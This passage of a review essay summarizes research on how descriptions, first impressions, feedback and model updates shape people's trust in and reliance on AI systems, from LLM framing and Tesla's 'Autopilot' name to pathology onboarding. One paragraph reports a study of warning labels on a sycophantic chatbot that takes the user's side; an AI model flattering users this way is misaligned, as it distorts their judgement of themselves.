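The companion video raised the first two ratings by about half a point each. It mentioned five of the 40 capacities, but the effect remained when the researchers excluded those five, so viewers had drawn conclusions beyond what they had heard. But the average was only 2.15 out of seven, so most viewers still doubted that LLMs have intentions or feelings. The machine and tool videos did not lower the ratings compared with no video, perhaps because most people already rated emotional capacities near the bottom of the scale.

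People trusted the models' output more after the tool video (4.77) than after the companion video (4.31), so seeing more of a mind in LLMs did not make people trust them more. This makes sense if people expect a tool to do its job and a companion to have moods and opinions. A company may not gain trust by giving its product a personality, at least when people want facts.

Nine months later, Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment with 604 new participants and added a test of reliance. Participants answered eight difficult factual questions, each with two possible answers, after reading a response to each from a fictitious LLM called Theta. Half the responses were wrong, and half contradicted themselves. The companion video again led people to attribute more mental capacities to LLMs, which is useful because few results in this area have been repeated in a second sample. But participants'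 answers agreed with Theta's about equally often whatever they had watched, from 74.4% after the tool video to 76.6% after the companion video.

The one exception was that participants who watched the machine video agreed with self-contradictory responses 57% of the time, compared with about 62% across all groups. Chen and colleagues suggest that presenting LLMs as machines may keep people alert. But the self-contradictory responses were correct as often as the others, so rejecting more of them would not by itself make people more accurate. The result also comes from a single experiment with an artificially unreliable system.

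Warnings can also change what people think of a system without removing its effect on them. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested labels on a chatbot that takes the user's side. The researchers measured how much people trusted the chatbot and how objective it seemed, and separately whether people thought they had behaved rightly in a situation and whether they meant to apologize. The labels changed people's view of the chatbot but did not remove its effect on their view of themselves, so measuring only trust would have made the labels look successful.

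### Stated accuracy

Vendors often state a model's accuracy as a number, which seems less open to interpretation than a metaphor. *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach, 2019) tested whether stated accuracy still affects people's trust once they have seen how the model performs for them. In the first experiment, 1,994 crowd workers predicted whether people at speed-dating events would want to see their dates again. For each of 40 dates, workers made a prediction, saw a statistical model's prediction and could then change their own.

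Yin and colleagues told some participants nothing about the model's accuracy and told others that it had been right in 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% of earlier cases. Each figure was true, because the researchers had built four models that had these accuracies on a test set of 500 people but made identical predictions for the 40 dates in the experiment. Halfway through, all participants learned their own accuracy on the first 20 dates and that the model had been right on 80% of them.

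The stated accuracy affected both how much people said they trusted the model and how often they changed their answers to match it. Every group received the same advice, so the differences came only from the stated accuracy. Unlike most of the metaphor studies, this experiment shows that a description can influence behaviour. The effect was smaller but still present after people had seen the model's results. A bonus of 10 cents for each correct answer made no significant difference.

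It was reasonable for participants to keep giving the stated accuracy some weight, provided that the cases behind it resembled theirs, because it came from many more cases than the 20 they had seen. A model that is right 90% of the time has about a 13% chance of getting 16 or fewer of 20 cases right, so a participant who had heard "90%" had little reason to abandon the figure. One who had heard "95%" had more reason, because a model that accurate would do so badly less than 2% of the time.

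Often they don't, as with the wrist program's overall figure of 77% in a children's hospital. A doctor there would also be unlikely to get a clear score after 20 cases, as these participants did.

In their second experiment, Yin and colleagues varied the accuracy participants observed. When the model got everything right in the first half, its stated accuracy still affected people's trust. When it got only 55% right, the stated accuracy had at most a very small effect afterwards. A third experiment found that observed accuracy affected trust regardless of the stated accuracy. An exploratory analysis also suggested that people trusted the model more if it had outperformed them, unless it had fallen far short of its stated accuracy. That exception resembles the effect described by contrast theory, because falling short seems to have reduced trust even when the model still predicted better than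 the participant.

Rechkemmer and Yin (2022), in *When Confidence Meets Accuracy*, studied the model's confidence in each prediction alongside its stated and observed accuracy. Both kinds of accuracy generally had more effect than confidence on people's willingness to follow the model. This supports the earlier findings, though it is not a fully independent replication because the two papers share an author. Yin and colleagues caution that their finding on bonuses may not apply to doctors making life-or-death decisions. Their main measure was how often people switched to the model's answer, whether that answer was right or wrong. It therefore shows that higher stated accuracy increases reliance, but not whether that reliance is appropriate.

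### An assistant that is right half the time

Kocielnik and colleagues studied how to introduce people to a system that will disappoint them. They built an email assistant that highlighted meeting requests and offered to add them to the user's calendar. People expected such an assistant to be about 75% accurate, so the researchers made theirs 50% accurate. They built one version that mostly avoided missing requests and another that mostly avoided false alarms. They expected people to prefer the second. Each of the 325 participants whose data they analysed handled 20 emails with one version.

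| | Version that avoids misses | Version that avoids false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Requests found | 5 | 5 |
| Requests missed | 2 | 8 |
| False alarms | 8 | 2 |
| Other emails correctly left alone | 5 | 5 |
| Actual accuracy | 50% | 50% |
| Accuracy as users judged it | 71% | 58% |
| Users' acceptance, out of 7 | 5.65 | 5.12 |

People preferred the version with more false alarms. Kocielnik and colleagues think this is because a false alarm was easy to ignore, while a missed meeting request meant reading the email closely and entering the meeting by hand. They would not expect the same preference everywhere. Users of a film recommender, for example, are more likely to notice a bad suggestion than a good film it left out.

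Two further explanations fit the numbers in the table. The second version had 13 real requests among its 20 emails and the first had only seven, and people with the second version had to schedule eight meetings by hand instead of two. They may have been rating that chore as well as the assistant. The researchers may also have misinterpreted the answers to the accuracy question. Its scale ran from "never correctly detects meetings" to "always correctly detects meeting", which sounds like a measure of the share of requests the assistant finds. The first version found five of seven, or 71%, exactly what its users estimated on average, so they may have understood the assistant better than the comparison with 50% implies.

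The researchers also tried three ways of preparing people, which took about 15 seconds to look at. One was a dial that gave the assistant's accuracy as 50%, another showed example sentences with the assistant's decision about each, and the third was a slider for choosing between more detections and fewer. In a preliminary study, with 116 people in the analysis, those who saw the dial expected an accuracy of 68%, while those who did not expected 79%. The dial therefore moved expectations less than halfway to the stated 50%. The examples made people feel they understood the assistant better, but the researchers did not test whether they did.

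In the main study, preparation helped only with the version that missed more requests. People who had seen one of the three designs before using that version rated their acceptance of it at 5.23 out of seven, compared with 4.56 among those who had seen none, and they were also more satisfied. Preparation made no reliable difference with the other version, which already performed about as well as people expected. Contrast theory would predict this pattern, but the unprepared groups had only 21 and 23 people, and the researchers had to drop the combinations of designs because the groups that saw them had differed from the start.

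Preparation made people more content with a weak assistant, but prepared and unprepared participants handled the emails with about the same accuracy and speed. Of the three designs, the slider had the clearest effect on acceptance. The researchers had fixed the assistant's performance in advance, however, so the slider seems to have given people only a feeling of control. That may be harmless for an email assistant, but in a hospital, an introduction that made doctors more tolerant of a program's errors without helping them catch any would be worse than no introduction.

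### Tesla's "Autopilot"

Tesla's Autopilot is the best-known example of a name that may lead people to expect too much. According to Fox Business' *Tesla dodges California license suspension after dropping misleading 'autopilot' marketing terms*, Autopilot matches a car's speed to the traffic and helps with steering within a marked lane. The driver has to stay alert throughout.

The most direct evidence on the effect of names comes from *What's in a Name?* (Teoh, 2020), a survey of more than 2,000 American drivers by the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety. Drivers heard the names of driver-assistance systems without the carmakers' names or any description of what the systems did. Of those asked about "Autopilot", 48% thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel while using it, compared with 33% or fewer for each of the four other names. Yet Autopilot required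 drivers to hold the wheel, whereas Cadillac's Super Cruise, one of the other four, was designed for hands-free driving on certain roads.

The survey measured what people infer from the name alone. Tesla owners also see a manual, on-screen warnings and the car's behaviour, any of which could correct that first impression. The survey is therefore good evidence that the name misleads people who know nothing else, but weak evidence that it makes owners drive less carefully.

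SCVNews' *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension After Administrative Case* describes how California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) pursued Tesla over its advertising. From May 2021, Tesla's marketing used the terms "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" and described trips with "no action required by the person in the driver's seat". The DMV filed accusations in November 2023, and Tesla later changed "Full Self-Driving Capability" to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". After a five-day hearing in July 2025, an administrative law judge concluded that the use of "Autopilot" was misleading and broke state law. The judge proposed a 30-day suspension of Tesla's licences to make and sell cars in the state.

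The DMV adopted the judge's findings on 16 December 2025 but softened the penalty. It put the manufacturing suspension on permanent hold and gave Tesla 60 days to act on the name, though the Los Angeles Times' *DMV decides not to suspend Tesla sales in California over deceptive marketing* (2026) gives the deadline as 90 days. On 17 February 2026 the DMV announced that Tesla had stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing and would keep its licences.

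Tesla has since dropped the remaining name in Europe, where it now calls the system "Tesla Assisted Driving". The change came after Germany called the old name misleading, Lambert reported on 9 October 2026 in *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback*. The system is still called "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" in the United States. Claims Journal's *Tesla Drops 'Self-Driving' Branding to Appease Europe Regulators* (2026) describes the change as a way to help win approval for the system in Europe.

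American buyers are also suing Tesla over its claims about self-driving. According to Law360's *Tesla Asks 9th Circ. To Decertify 'Full Self-Driving' Ad Class*, the company has asked a federal appeals court to stop them from suing as a group, arguing that nothing proves they all saw the disputed statement on its website. This uncertainty is also a problem for researchers. A buyer who never visited the website could have picked up the same expectation from the name, a news report or a neighbour, and a survey taken afterwards could not easily identify the source.

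None of these proceedings shows whether the name changes how people drive. The California case was about whether the advertising was misleading, which a regulator can decide without measuring drivers' attention to the road. In 2025, a Miami jury found Tesla partly responsible for a fatal crash involving Autopilot, but one crash can't show what the driver would have done if the system had had a different name. Comparing European and American drivers now that the names differ would not help much either, because their roads and rules also differ. An experiment in a driving simulator would give a clearer answer. Researchers could give everyone the same system and instructions, call it "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" for a random half and "Assisted Driving" for the rest, and measure how long drivers look away from the road and how quickly they take over when the system fails.

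## Do first impressions last once people gain experience?

Experiments suggest that using an AI system only partly corrects the ideas people get from a misleading name or description. People revise their ideas when they see the system succeed or fail, but what they see first can still affect their later judgement, and they learn little from failures they never see. A correct idea can also become wrong if the developer updates the system.

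Psychologists call the lasting influence of early information "anchoring" or a "primacy effect". Researchers also use "anchoring" for the influence of a single AI suggestion on a single decision. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), for example, pathology professionals moved their assessments towards an AI system's output.

### Seeing strengths or weaknesses first

Nourani, Roy and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of User Backgrounds and Impressions*, report an experiment that they had already presented at conferences in 2020 and 2021. They recruited 116 students and analysed results from 110. Each student used an AI tool to search 30 cooking videos and decide whether kitchen staff were following nine rules, such as a limit on how many days a week they could use pineapples. The tool recognized some things well, including carrots, but others poorly, including pineapples.

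Four of the rules depended on things the tool recognized well, four depended on things it recognized badly, and the ninth checked that students were paying attention. The researchers randomly assigned 57 students to start with the tool's strengths and 53 to start with its weaknesses. About half of each group also saw explanations, including the video segments behind each answer and the tool's confidence in its detections. Afterwards, everyone estimated how accurately the tool detected particular items.

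| Measure | Students who saw weaknesses first | Effect size (partial η²) |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers about the rules | Fewer | 0.058 |
| Estimated accuracy on the tool's strengths | Lower, and too low | 0.056 |
| Confidence in those estimates | Lower | 0.036 |
| Reported use of explanations, among those who had them | Lower | 0.030 |
| Estimated accuracy on the tool's weaknesses | No significant difference | |

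Partial η² is the share of variation in a measure that one factor explains, after excluding the variation that other factors explain. A value of 0.058 is a moderate effect, corresponding to a difference of about half a standard deviation between the two groups.

Seeing the tool's strengths first therefore gave students a better idea of what it did well, but they made more mistakes with it than students who saw its weaknesses first. Seeing weaknesses first made students underestimate the tool. The students gave their estimates after checking all nine rules, so those who started with strengths had just seen the tool's failures and still thought better of its strengths. This is good evidence that early impressions outweighed recent ones, at least over a task that took about 20 minutes.

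The evidence for over-reliance is less direct, because Nourani and colleagues inferred it from the students' mistakes and their reported use of the explanations. But students who saw the tool's strengths first also reached the difficult rules last, when they may have been tired, and they made about as many searches per rule as the others. A record of how often each student accepted a wrong answer from the tool would have settled the question.

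Explanations did not undo the first impression. They had no significant effect on mistakes or on estimates of the tool's accuracy. In a separate test, students predicted whether the tool would match a picture to a search. They were right about 60% of the time, whether or not they had seen explanations, compared with 50% for guessing. But those who had seen explanations were more confident. They had also needed fewer searches per rule, so explanations may have saved them some work.

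The students needed no special knowledge for this task, and experts may respond differently. In an earlier experiment, *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust* (Nourani, King and Ragan, 2020) found that people's first impressions of a system varied with their knowledge of its subject.

### Recovering from a bad start

*Second chance for a first impression?* (Tolmeijer, Gadiraju and colleagues, 2021) followed people for longer. In three sessions held two days apart, 201 participants completed two housing searches per session. Only one of the 12 homes in each search met all the requirements, and participants earned a 25 pence bonus for finding it. They could look through the homes themselves or ask what they believed was an intelligent system for a suggestion, which they could check before submitting. The suggestions within a session were either all correct or all wrong, and the researchers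 randomly assigned participants to one of the eight possible sequences across the three sessions.

Participants rated their trust in the system after each session. Those who had a bad session followed by two good ones trusted it more after each good session. Their average trust across the three sessions did not differ significantly from that of people whose one bad session came later. So trust can recover from a bad first session if the system then works well for long enough.

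One good session raised trust more when it came first than when it came last. Averaged over all three sessions, people who had two bad sessions and then a good one trusted the system no more than people who had three bad sessions (p = 0.96). People whose good session came first trusted it more than either group. But if trust changes slowly, an early success raises the later ratings too, so the average favours it. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much trust people regained in the final session.

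People's decisions in the second session, calculated here from the paper's published proportions, add something that the trust ratings don't show.

| In the second session | After a good first session | After a bad first session |
|---|---|---|
| Looked at the system's suggestion | 76% | 57% |
| Submitted it after looking, when it was correct | 60% | 57% |
| Submitted it after looking, when it was wrong | 36% | 8% |

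A bad start led to some disuse, mostly because people asked for suggestions less often. When they did ask, they accepted correct suggestions about as often as people who had had a good start, and accepted far fewer wrong ones. This fits the cooking experiment, where early successes led to more mistakes.

The effect of a good start on wrong decisions may not last. In the third session, people who had already had two good sessions accepted only about 11% of the wrong suggestions they looked at. They may have become better at checking, since people found the right home in 92% of third-session tasks overall, compared with 78% in the first. Checking was fairly easy here because anyone could compare a home with a list of requirements. A doctor can't check a fracture label this way, so a bad start might make her reject more correct advice than these participants did.

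Trust also recovers in automated driving. Kraus et al. (2019), in *The more you know*, found that trust fell after a malfunction but returned as people continued to use the system. In their second study, trust did not fall after a malfunction among people who had a more transparent version.

### Warnings about failures that never come

Adaptive cruise control keeps a car at a set speed and slows it down to keep a safe distance from the car ahead. It can't handle every situation, so the driver needs to know when to take over. Beggiato and Krems (2013), in *The evolution of mental model, trust and acceptance of adaptive cruise control*, tested whether the description drivers read beforehand still matters once they have used the system. They chose 51 drivers from 396 applicants and divided them into three matched groups. One group read a correct description that listed the possible failures,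 another read an incomplete one that left them out, and the third read an incorrect one. They then followed the groups over several drives.

Experience brought the groups' mental models closer together, but the description drivers had read still affected their trust. Drivers who had read the incomplete description lost trust as they encountered failures it had not mentioned, while those who knew about the failures in advance did not. *Changes in motivational and higher level cognitive processes*, a dissertation on automation in cars, similarly concludes that incorrect and incomplete mental models converged with experience, but that drivers' initial models continued to influence how they learned and how much they trusted the system.

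Warnings about failures that drivers never encountered tended to fade from their mental models. This is useful if the warning was false, but dangerous if the failure is real and rare. Suppose a cruise control loses track of the car ahead on one trip in 200. A driver has about a 61% chance of making 100 trips without seeing this happen (0.995 to the power of 100). She may then conclude that the warning was exaggerated, even though most drivers given a correct warning would have the same experience.

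Longer use doesn't always bring people's trust in line with a system's reliability. In *Designer Driving*, Kazi et al. had 15 drivers use a simulated cruise control over ten days. It was 100% reliable for some drivers, 50% reliable for others and completely unreliable for the rest. Reliability influenced trust overall, and trust rose over time among drivers with the reliable system, but drivers' trust still did not properly match how reliable their system was. The groups were too small to show how common such mismatches are.

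### Learning from surprises

People seem to revise a mental model most readily when something contradicts it and they soon find out why. Gero, Ashktorab and colleagues (2020) studied this in *Mental Models of AI Agents in a Cooperative Game Setting*, using a word game in which one player gives one-word hints and the other guesses the target word. In their first study, 11 people recruited at IBM thought aloud while playing with an AI agent called WordBot.

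Unexpected moves were the most common topic, with 18 of the 100 remarks the researchers analysed. One player was confused to get both "chill" and "hectic" as hints. Another had assumed WordBot gave only synonyms, but learned from playing that it also gave antonyms. Players often changed their minds in this way when they saw the target word, because they could then work out what the hints had meant.

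But players drew different conclusions from the same surprise. Some made excuses for WordBot's bad hints or thought they were being stupid themselves. Others blamed WordBot at once and were slow to consider that they had misunderstood a good hint. A surprise therefore shows people that something in their model is wrong, but not which part to change.

In a larger online study, 89 people guessed words from WordBot's hints for either five or ten rounds, then answered questions about how it worked. Those who played ten rounds did not have more accurate mental models than those who played five, but Gero and colleagues found differences between people who won more and less often. Higher scores in the table mean stronger agreement.

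| Statement about WordBot | More frequent winners | Less frequent winners | What WordBot did |
|---|---|---|---|
| It adjusts its hints to your guesses | 3.9 | 4.6 | Rarely |
| It remembers earlier rounds | 3.6 | 4.4 | Never |
| It gives many antonyms as hints | 3.5 | 4.6 | 11% of the time |

A better mental model may have helped people win, or winning may have given them clearer evidence about WordBot. The study can't separate these explanations. It is easier to see why playing more rounds did not help. Players can see an antonym as soon as the target word appears, but nothing on the screen shows that WordBot keeps no information from the previous round. They would have to suspect this and test it, and ten ordinary rounds give them little reason to.

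### When feedback comes too late or tells too little

WordBot's players saw the target word soon after a confusing hint, but a doctor may not learn for weeks that she and the wrist program missed a fracture. By then she may have forgotten the program's label.

Feedback can also show people some kinds of error more often than others. The cooking tool sorted videos into those that matched a search and those that did not. The list of matches was usually shorter, so students could check it for false alarms more easily than they could search the longer list for videos the tool had missed. Nourani and colleagues suspect that neither group saw many of these misses, which would explain why the order of the rules made no difference to students' estimates of the tool's weaknesses. Similarly, a doctor who doesn't check labels she already trusts won't see the errors among them.

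Acting on an AI system's prediction sometimes makes it impossible to tell whether the prediction was right. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) imagines a doctor who uses an AI system to predict which patients will soon return to hospital, so that she can offer them extra support. If the system predicts that a patient will return and he stays well after getting the support, she can't tell whether the support worked or the prediction was wrong. She gets clearer feedback on patients who received no support, but those are mostly the ones the system predicted would not return. Over a year, she could learn a lot about the cases it misses but very little about its false alarms.

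### When an update moves the errors

Suppose the doctor nevertheless learns, correctly, that she can trust the system on elderly patients. The developer then replaces it with a version that is right 98% of the time instead of 95%, but makes errors on elderly patients. Her mental model was right about the old version, but following it now leads her to accept the new version's mistakes.

Bansal and colleagues tested this problem with their assembly-line game and its simulated AI, Marvin. Workers played 150 rounds, and after the first 75 an update raised Marvin's accuracy from 80% to 85%. For some workers, Marvin's errors kept the same pattern. For others, the pattern narrowed, for instance from all blue squares to only small blue squares. For a third group, the update introduced errors on objects that Marvin had previously got right.

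Workers earned more after the update that narrowed Marvin's pattern of errors. But those whose update introduced new errors did worse than they would have with the old, less accurate Marvin, because they had to learn a new error boundary. Their performance dropped at the update and later stabilized.

The game's payoffs made this result likely, since workers gained 4 cents for accepting a correct recommendation and lost 16 for accepting a wrong one. A worker who knew exactly when the old Marvin failed would earn an average of 3.2 cents per round (80% of 4), and could earn 3.4 cents with the new one. Over the remaining 75 rounds, that adds up to 15 cents, less than the loss from accepting one wrong recommendation while learning the new pattern. With more rounds or a larger improvement in accuracy, even an update with new errors could eventually have raised earnings. The experiment is therefore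 better evidence that users make costly mistakes while relearning than that they should avoid such updates.

An update is fully compatible with the old version if it gets every case right that the old version got right. Few updates manage this, so Bansal and colleagues measure compatibility with a score:

compatibility = cases that both versions get right ÷ cases that the old version got right.

An invented example with the wrist program shows what the score does and doesn't measure. The doctor follows the old version on adults' images but relies on her own reading for children's, and she reads 30 of the 40 children's images correctly. The developer is considering two updates.

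| | Old version | Update A | Update B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct on adults (60) | 57 | 50 | 59 |
| Correct on children (40) | 20 | 39 | 30 |
| Correct in total | 77 | 89 | 89 |
| Old correct answers that it keeps | | 67 of 77 | 67 of 77 |
| Compatibility score | | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Doctor's total if she keeps her old rule | 87 | 80 | 89 |

The two updates are equally accurate, and each gets ten images wrong that the old version got right. Update A's new errors are all on adults, where the doctor trusts the program, so her total falls by seven. Update B's new errors are all on children, where she ignores the program, so they don't lower her total. Bansal and colleagues call an update "locally compatible" with a user's mental model if it is still correct in every case where the old version was right and the user trusted it. By this definition, only Update B is locally compatible with the doctor's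 mental model.

Developers who don't know what each user believes can still try to keep the overall score high. Bansal and colleagues propose changing how they train the new version. Training normally penalizes a model for its errors without considering what the previous version did. Their method adds a further penalty for errors on cases that the old version got right:

total penalty = ordinary penalty + λ × penalty on cases the old version got right.

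If λ is 1, errors on those cases count twice. A larger λ makes the new version more compatible, but eventually less accurate.

The researchers tested this method on data about reoffending, hospital deaths and credit risk. *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (2019) also reports this work. They trained one model on 200 examples and its replacement on 5,000. With ordinary training, the replacement was more accurate but often incompatible. In the worst case, the new model of hospital deaths was right on only 40% of the cases the old one had got right. Most real updates probably change less than this, because developers rarely start with so few examples. The extra penalty usually made the replacement somewhat more compatible with little loss of accuracy, though achieving high compatibility reduced accuracy more.

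*Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) extends the method by adapting the penalty to each user. In one test, choosing the best version for each user improved the trade-off between compatibility and accuracy by about 13% on average, but the gains varied widely. Personalization could help the wrist doctor, but a hospital may not want its doctors to use programs that give different labels for the same image.

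Bansal and colleagues suggest that developers could also release a partly compatible update if they can explain to users what has changed. They did not test such explanations, but the doctor with Update A would need to learn only that the program now reads children's images better than she does. She could then accept all its labels and raise her total from 80 to 89.

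## What should onboarding tell users about an AI system?

The doctor needed only one new fact to use the updated wrist program well. Many other facts about the program are true but would not change her decisions, and a half-hour introduction has room for only a few. Researchers at Google had to choose which facts to include when they introduced users to an AI assistant they had built for diagnosing prostate cancer, and they published an unusually detailed account of what they told users and why.

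### What pathologists wanted to know

*Hello AI* (Cai, Winter, Wilcox and colleagues, 2019) reports interviews with 21 pathologists before, during and after they saw an AI assistant's predictions for prostate cancer. Pathologists examine tissue samples, or biopsies, and grade any cancer by how aggressive it looks. The assistant, developed by Google, marked suspected cancer on a digital image of the tissue and suggested a grade.

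Besides the reasons behind each prediction, the pathologists wanted to know general facts about the assistant before they started using it. They compared these to what they know about a colleague whose second opinion they seek, such as how strict her standards are. The table applies their questions to the wrist program.

| What pathologists wanted to know | The same question about the wrist program |
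|---|---|
| Capabilities and limits, especially in cases people find hard | How accurate is it on children, or on cracks that doctors often miss? |
| Inputs | Does it use only the X-ray, or also the notes on where the wrist hurts? |
| Source of the labels treated as correct | Who decided which training images showed a fracture? |
| Leanings | Does it tend towards "fracture" when an image is unclear? |
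| Design objective | Did its developers try harder to avoid missed fractures or false alarms? |

The source of the labels matters because a model learns to reproduce the judgments of whoever supplied them. If general doctors labelled the wrist images, a program that matches the labels 95% of the time also reproduces some of those doctors' mistakes. The design objective affects how much a user should trust each answer. If the developers tuned the program to miss very few fractures, it will probably raise more false alarms, so a doctor has more reason to trust a "no fracture" answer than a "fracture" answer.

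These interviews are good evidence of what specialists ask for, but they can't show which answers would improve a diagnosis. People may also ask for information they then don't use.

### Turning accuracy into a rule

Many of the same researchers then tried to write materials that answered these questions. *Onboarding Materials as Cross-functional Boundary Objects for Developing AI Assistants* (Cai, Winter and colleagues, 2021) reports that common measures such as precision and recall did not help pathologists decide when to rely on the assistant. Precision is the share of an AI system's positive results that are correct, and recall is the share of actual positive cases that it finds.

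Part of the problem was that pathologists didn't know their own accuracy on each type of case, so they had nothing to compare the numbers with. They also cared about the direction of an error, since grading a cancer too high has different consequences from grading it too low. And they began each case with a first impression. A pathologist who thought a cancer was grade group 2 wanted to know how likely she and the assistant each were to be grading too high.

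An invented example shows why we can't answer that from precision. Two assistants each suggest grade group 1, the least aggressive, for 100 biopsies. Each is correct on 85 of them. The pathologist agrees on 80 of the 100 but leans towards grade group 2 on the other 20.

| | Correct where she agrees (80) | Correct where she leans towards group 2 (20) | Precision for group 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant A | 71 | 14 | 85% |
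| Assistant B | 79 | 6 | 85% |

When she disagrees with Assistant A, she should usually defer to it, because it is right in 14 of the 20 cases. When she disagrees with Assistant B, which has the same precision, she should usually keep her own grade, provided that the cancers it gets wrong really are grade group 2.

Google's engineers had already begun comparing their model with general pathologists working alone. They found the model was much better at telling grade group 1 from grade group 2 and could help pathologists avoid grading group 1 cancers too high. The team turned this into a rule that pathologists who are unsure between the two groups should carefully consider the assistant's suggestion when it is group 1.

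The rule applies when the pathologist is unsure, and it describes her likely mistake as well as the assistant's strength. This gives her what Holstein and Satzger call complementarity awareness, which a list of the assistant's scores would not. But the rule covers only one kind of disagreement, so it offers no guidance to a pathologist who thinks a cancer is group 1 when the assistant suggests group 2.

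### Did the rule improve diagnoses?

The team put the rule in a slide deck, along with facts about the training data, the model's inputs, the experts who had labelled the biopsies, and the assistant's strengths and weaknesses. Twenty pathologists read the deck and then graded biopsies with and without the assistant. They also received a short summary in each of the eight weeks they reviewed cases.

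With the assistant, pathologists' agreement with urological cancer specialists rose from 69.7% to 75.3% (Steiner, Nagpal and colleagues, 2020, *Evaluation of the use of combined artificial intelligence and pathologist assessment*). Every pathologist had received the onboarding, so the study doesn't show how much of the gain came from it. On grade group 1 biopsies, where the rule should have helped most, agreement rose by 6.2 percentage points, only slightly more than the overall 5.6. The rule was therefore probably not the main source of the improvement, although the margins of error are wide enough to allow for a larger effect.

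Seventeen of the 20 pathologists gave feedback afterwards. Nine mentioned the rule when asked what they had found valuable, and several called it the most useful part of the onboarding. Cai and colleagues then compared the accuracy of those nine with that of the other eight.

| | Accuracy without AI | Accuracy with AI | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalled the rule (9 pathologists) | 71% | 78% | 7 points |
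| Did not recall it (8 pathologists) | 69% | 72% | 3 points |

The two groups were about equally accurate when they worked alone, with a difference of two points that was not statistically significant. With the assistant, they differed by six points, which was significant. This fits the idea that remembering the rule helped.

But the researchers chose this comparison after the study and didn't randomly assign pathologists to remember the rule. The nine may have been more interested in the assistant, and so read the slides more closely and made better use of its suggestions generally. Pathologists who had avoided several mistakes by following the rule could also have remembered it for that reason. Some of the eight who didn't mention the rule may still have remembered it, because they were describing what stood out, not taking a memory test. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison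 can't establish causation.

A randomized trial could show whether the rule works. Half the pathologists would get the full slides, and the other half would get the same slides without the rule. If the rule works, the pathologists who got it should do better mainly when they hesitate between groups 1 and 2 and the assistant suggests group 1. If they did better on every type of case, that would suggest another cause, such as greater attention. The trial is worth running because clear rules don't guarantee better decisions. In *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (2023), algorithm-generated lessons did not improve accuracy on one of the tasks.

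### Forgetting and reminders

Almost half the respondents didn't mention the rule, despite weekly summaries, which some may never have read. One pathologist admitted that they should probably have reread the material after a couple of weeks of use. Another found the material hard to absorb before seeing how the tools worked, which suggests that the same slides might have taught more after a few practice cases. Some bookmarked the summary to return to later.

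Cai and colleagues suggest building reminders into users' ordinary work. For example, the software could show the rule when a pathologist enters grade group 2 and the assistant suggests group 1. She would see the rule when she could use it, but might start dismissing it if it appeared too often. A reminder that appears only when she disagrees with the assistant could also push her towards the assistant's answer when she had good reason to differ. The team did not test such a design.

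Pathologists also remembered other parts of the onboarding. One might have ignored the assistant more often if they hadn't known how well it agreed with specialists. Another found it useful to know in advance that it would sometimes label artefacts (marks left by tissue preparation) as cancer. Similarly, drivers in Beggiato and Krems's cruise control study who knew about failures in advance did not lose trust when they encountered them.

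### How writing the materials changed the model

The team could not answer some of the pathologists' questions because it had never collected the necessary data. For instance, pathologists wanted to know how the assistant handled crushed tissue or cancers with an unusual growth pattern. The people labelling the biopsies had recorded the grade, which the model had to predict, but not these features, so no one could calculate the model's accuracy on each type.

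Adding the labels would have taken a lot of experts' time, and at first the team did not do it. When the model later stopped improving, the engineers thought it might help to study the types of case it got wrong. They then paid for the extra labels, which also gave the onboarding team its answers. The pathologists' questions had shown which data was needed, but the engineers' wish for a better model seems to have justified the cost.

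Pathologists' questions also led the developers to change the model. Pathologists worried more about missed tumours than about false alarms, since they could inspect and reject a false alarm but might never look again at tissue the assistant had left unmarked. The eye-tracking study of breast screening partly supports this worry, because readers caught far fewer of the cancers that the AI had failed to mark. The team tuned the model to miss less tumour and added more training examples of tissue that pathologists found difficult. Such a change makes older onboarding materials out of date, because users should expect more false alarms from the new version.

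Writing the materials also brought together what different engineers knew about the model's odd errors, which no one had listed before. For example, the model could split a single gland in two and label one half cancerous, which no pathologist would do. The team told users that the model had learned to match visual patterns with diseases rather than learning biology from a textbook, and gave an example or two of the strange errors that could result. This explanation gave users a small piece of a structural model. It also prepared them for such errors, since a pathologist who sees a half-cancerous gland without warning may stop trusting an assistant that is reliable in most other cases.

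The assistant's developers wrote the case study, and they give no figures for how much these changes improved the model. They recommend writing onboarding materials early in development, when the data and the objective are easier to change.

### Is it enough to disclose what the AI can't see?

When Cai and colleagues asked an engineer on another project to describe a model's inputs, the engineer answered "images and metadata". They got a more useful answer when they asked which inputs a doctor would normally consider that the model did not. The engineer then explained, for example, that the model had no information about how a disease had progressed over time.

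In *Human-AI Interaction Design Standards*, Zhao and Xu (2025) recommend that systems tell users when a prediction rests on incomplete data, and expect this to reduce the risk of over-reliance. Users who know about a missing input seem likely to make up for it themselves. An experiment by Chen, Gao and Liang (2025), in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, partly tests this assumption.

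The 752 participants played hiring managers who screened job applicants with advice from Google's large language model Gemini 2.5 Pro. For the first 20 applicants, both the participant and the AI saw ratings for education and experience. For the next 20, the participant also saw a rating for personality fit, as if from an interview, and the researchers explained that the AI did not have it. Personality fit mattered most in the formula that determined who should be hired. One extra point multiplied an applicant's odds of being a correct hire by about 4.5, compared with 2.7 for education and 3.3 for experience.

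Participants first made a decision alone, then saw the AI's recommendation and made a final decision. They earned 7.5 cents for each correct answer. The researchers randomly assigned them to see no reasoning from the AI, a brief version of its reasoning or an extensive one.

| | No reasoning | Brief reasoning | Extensive reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI when both had the same information | 88.7% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
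| Agreed with the AI when it lacked a rating | 77.3% | 81.3% | 81.7% |
| Gain in accuracy from having the extra rating | 18.2 points | 16.2 points | 15.0 points |

All three groups agreed with the AI less often once they had information that it lacked, and their decisions became much more accurate. But agreement fell less and accuracy improved less among those who saw the AI's reasoning, even though they knew what the AI was missing and had already reached their own answer. The length of the reasoning made little difference.

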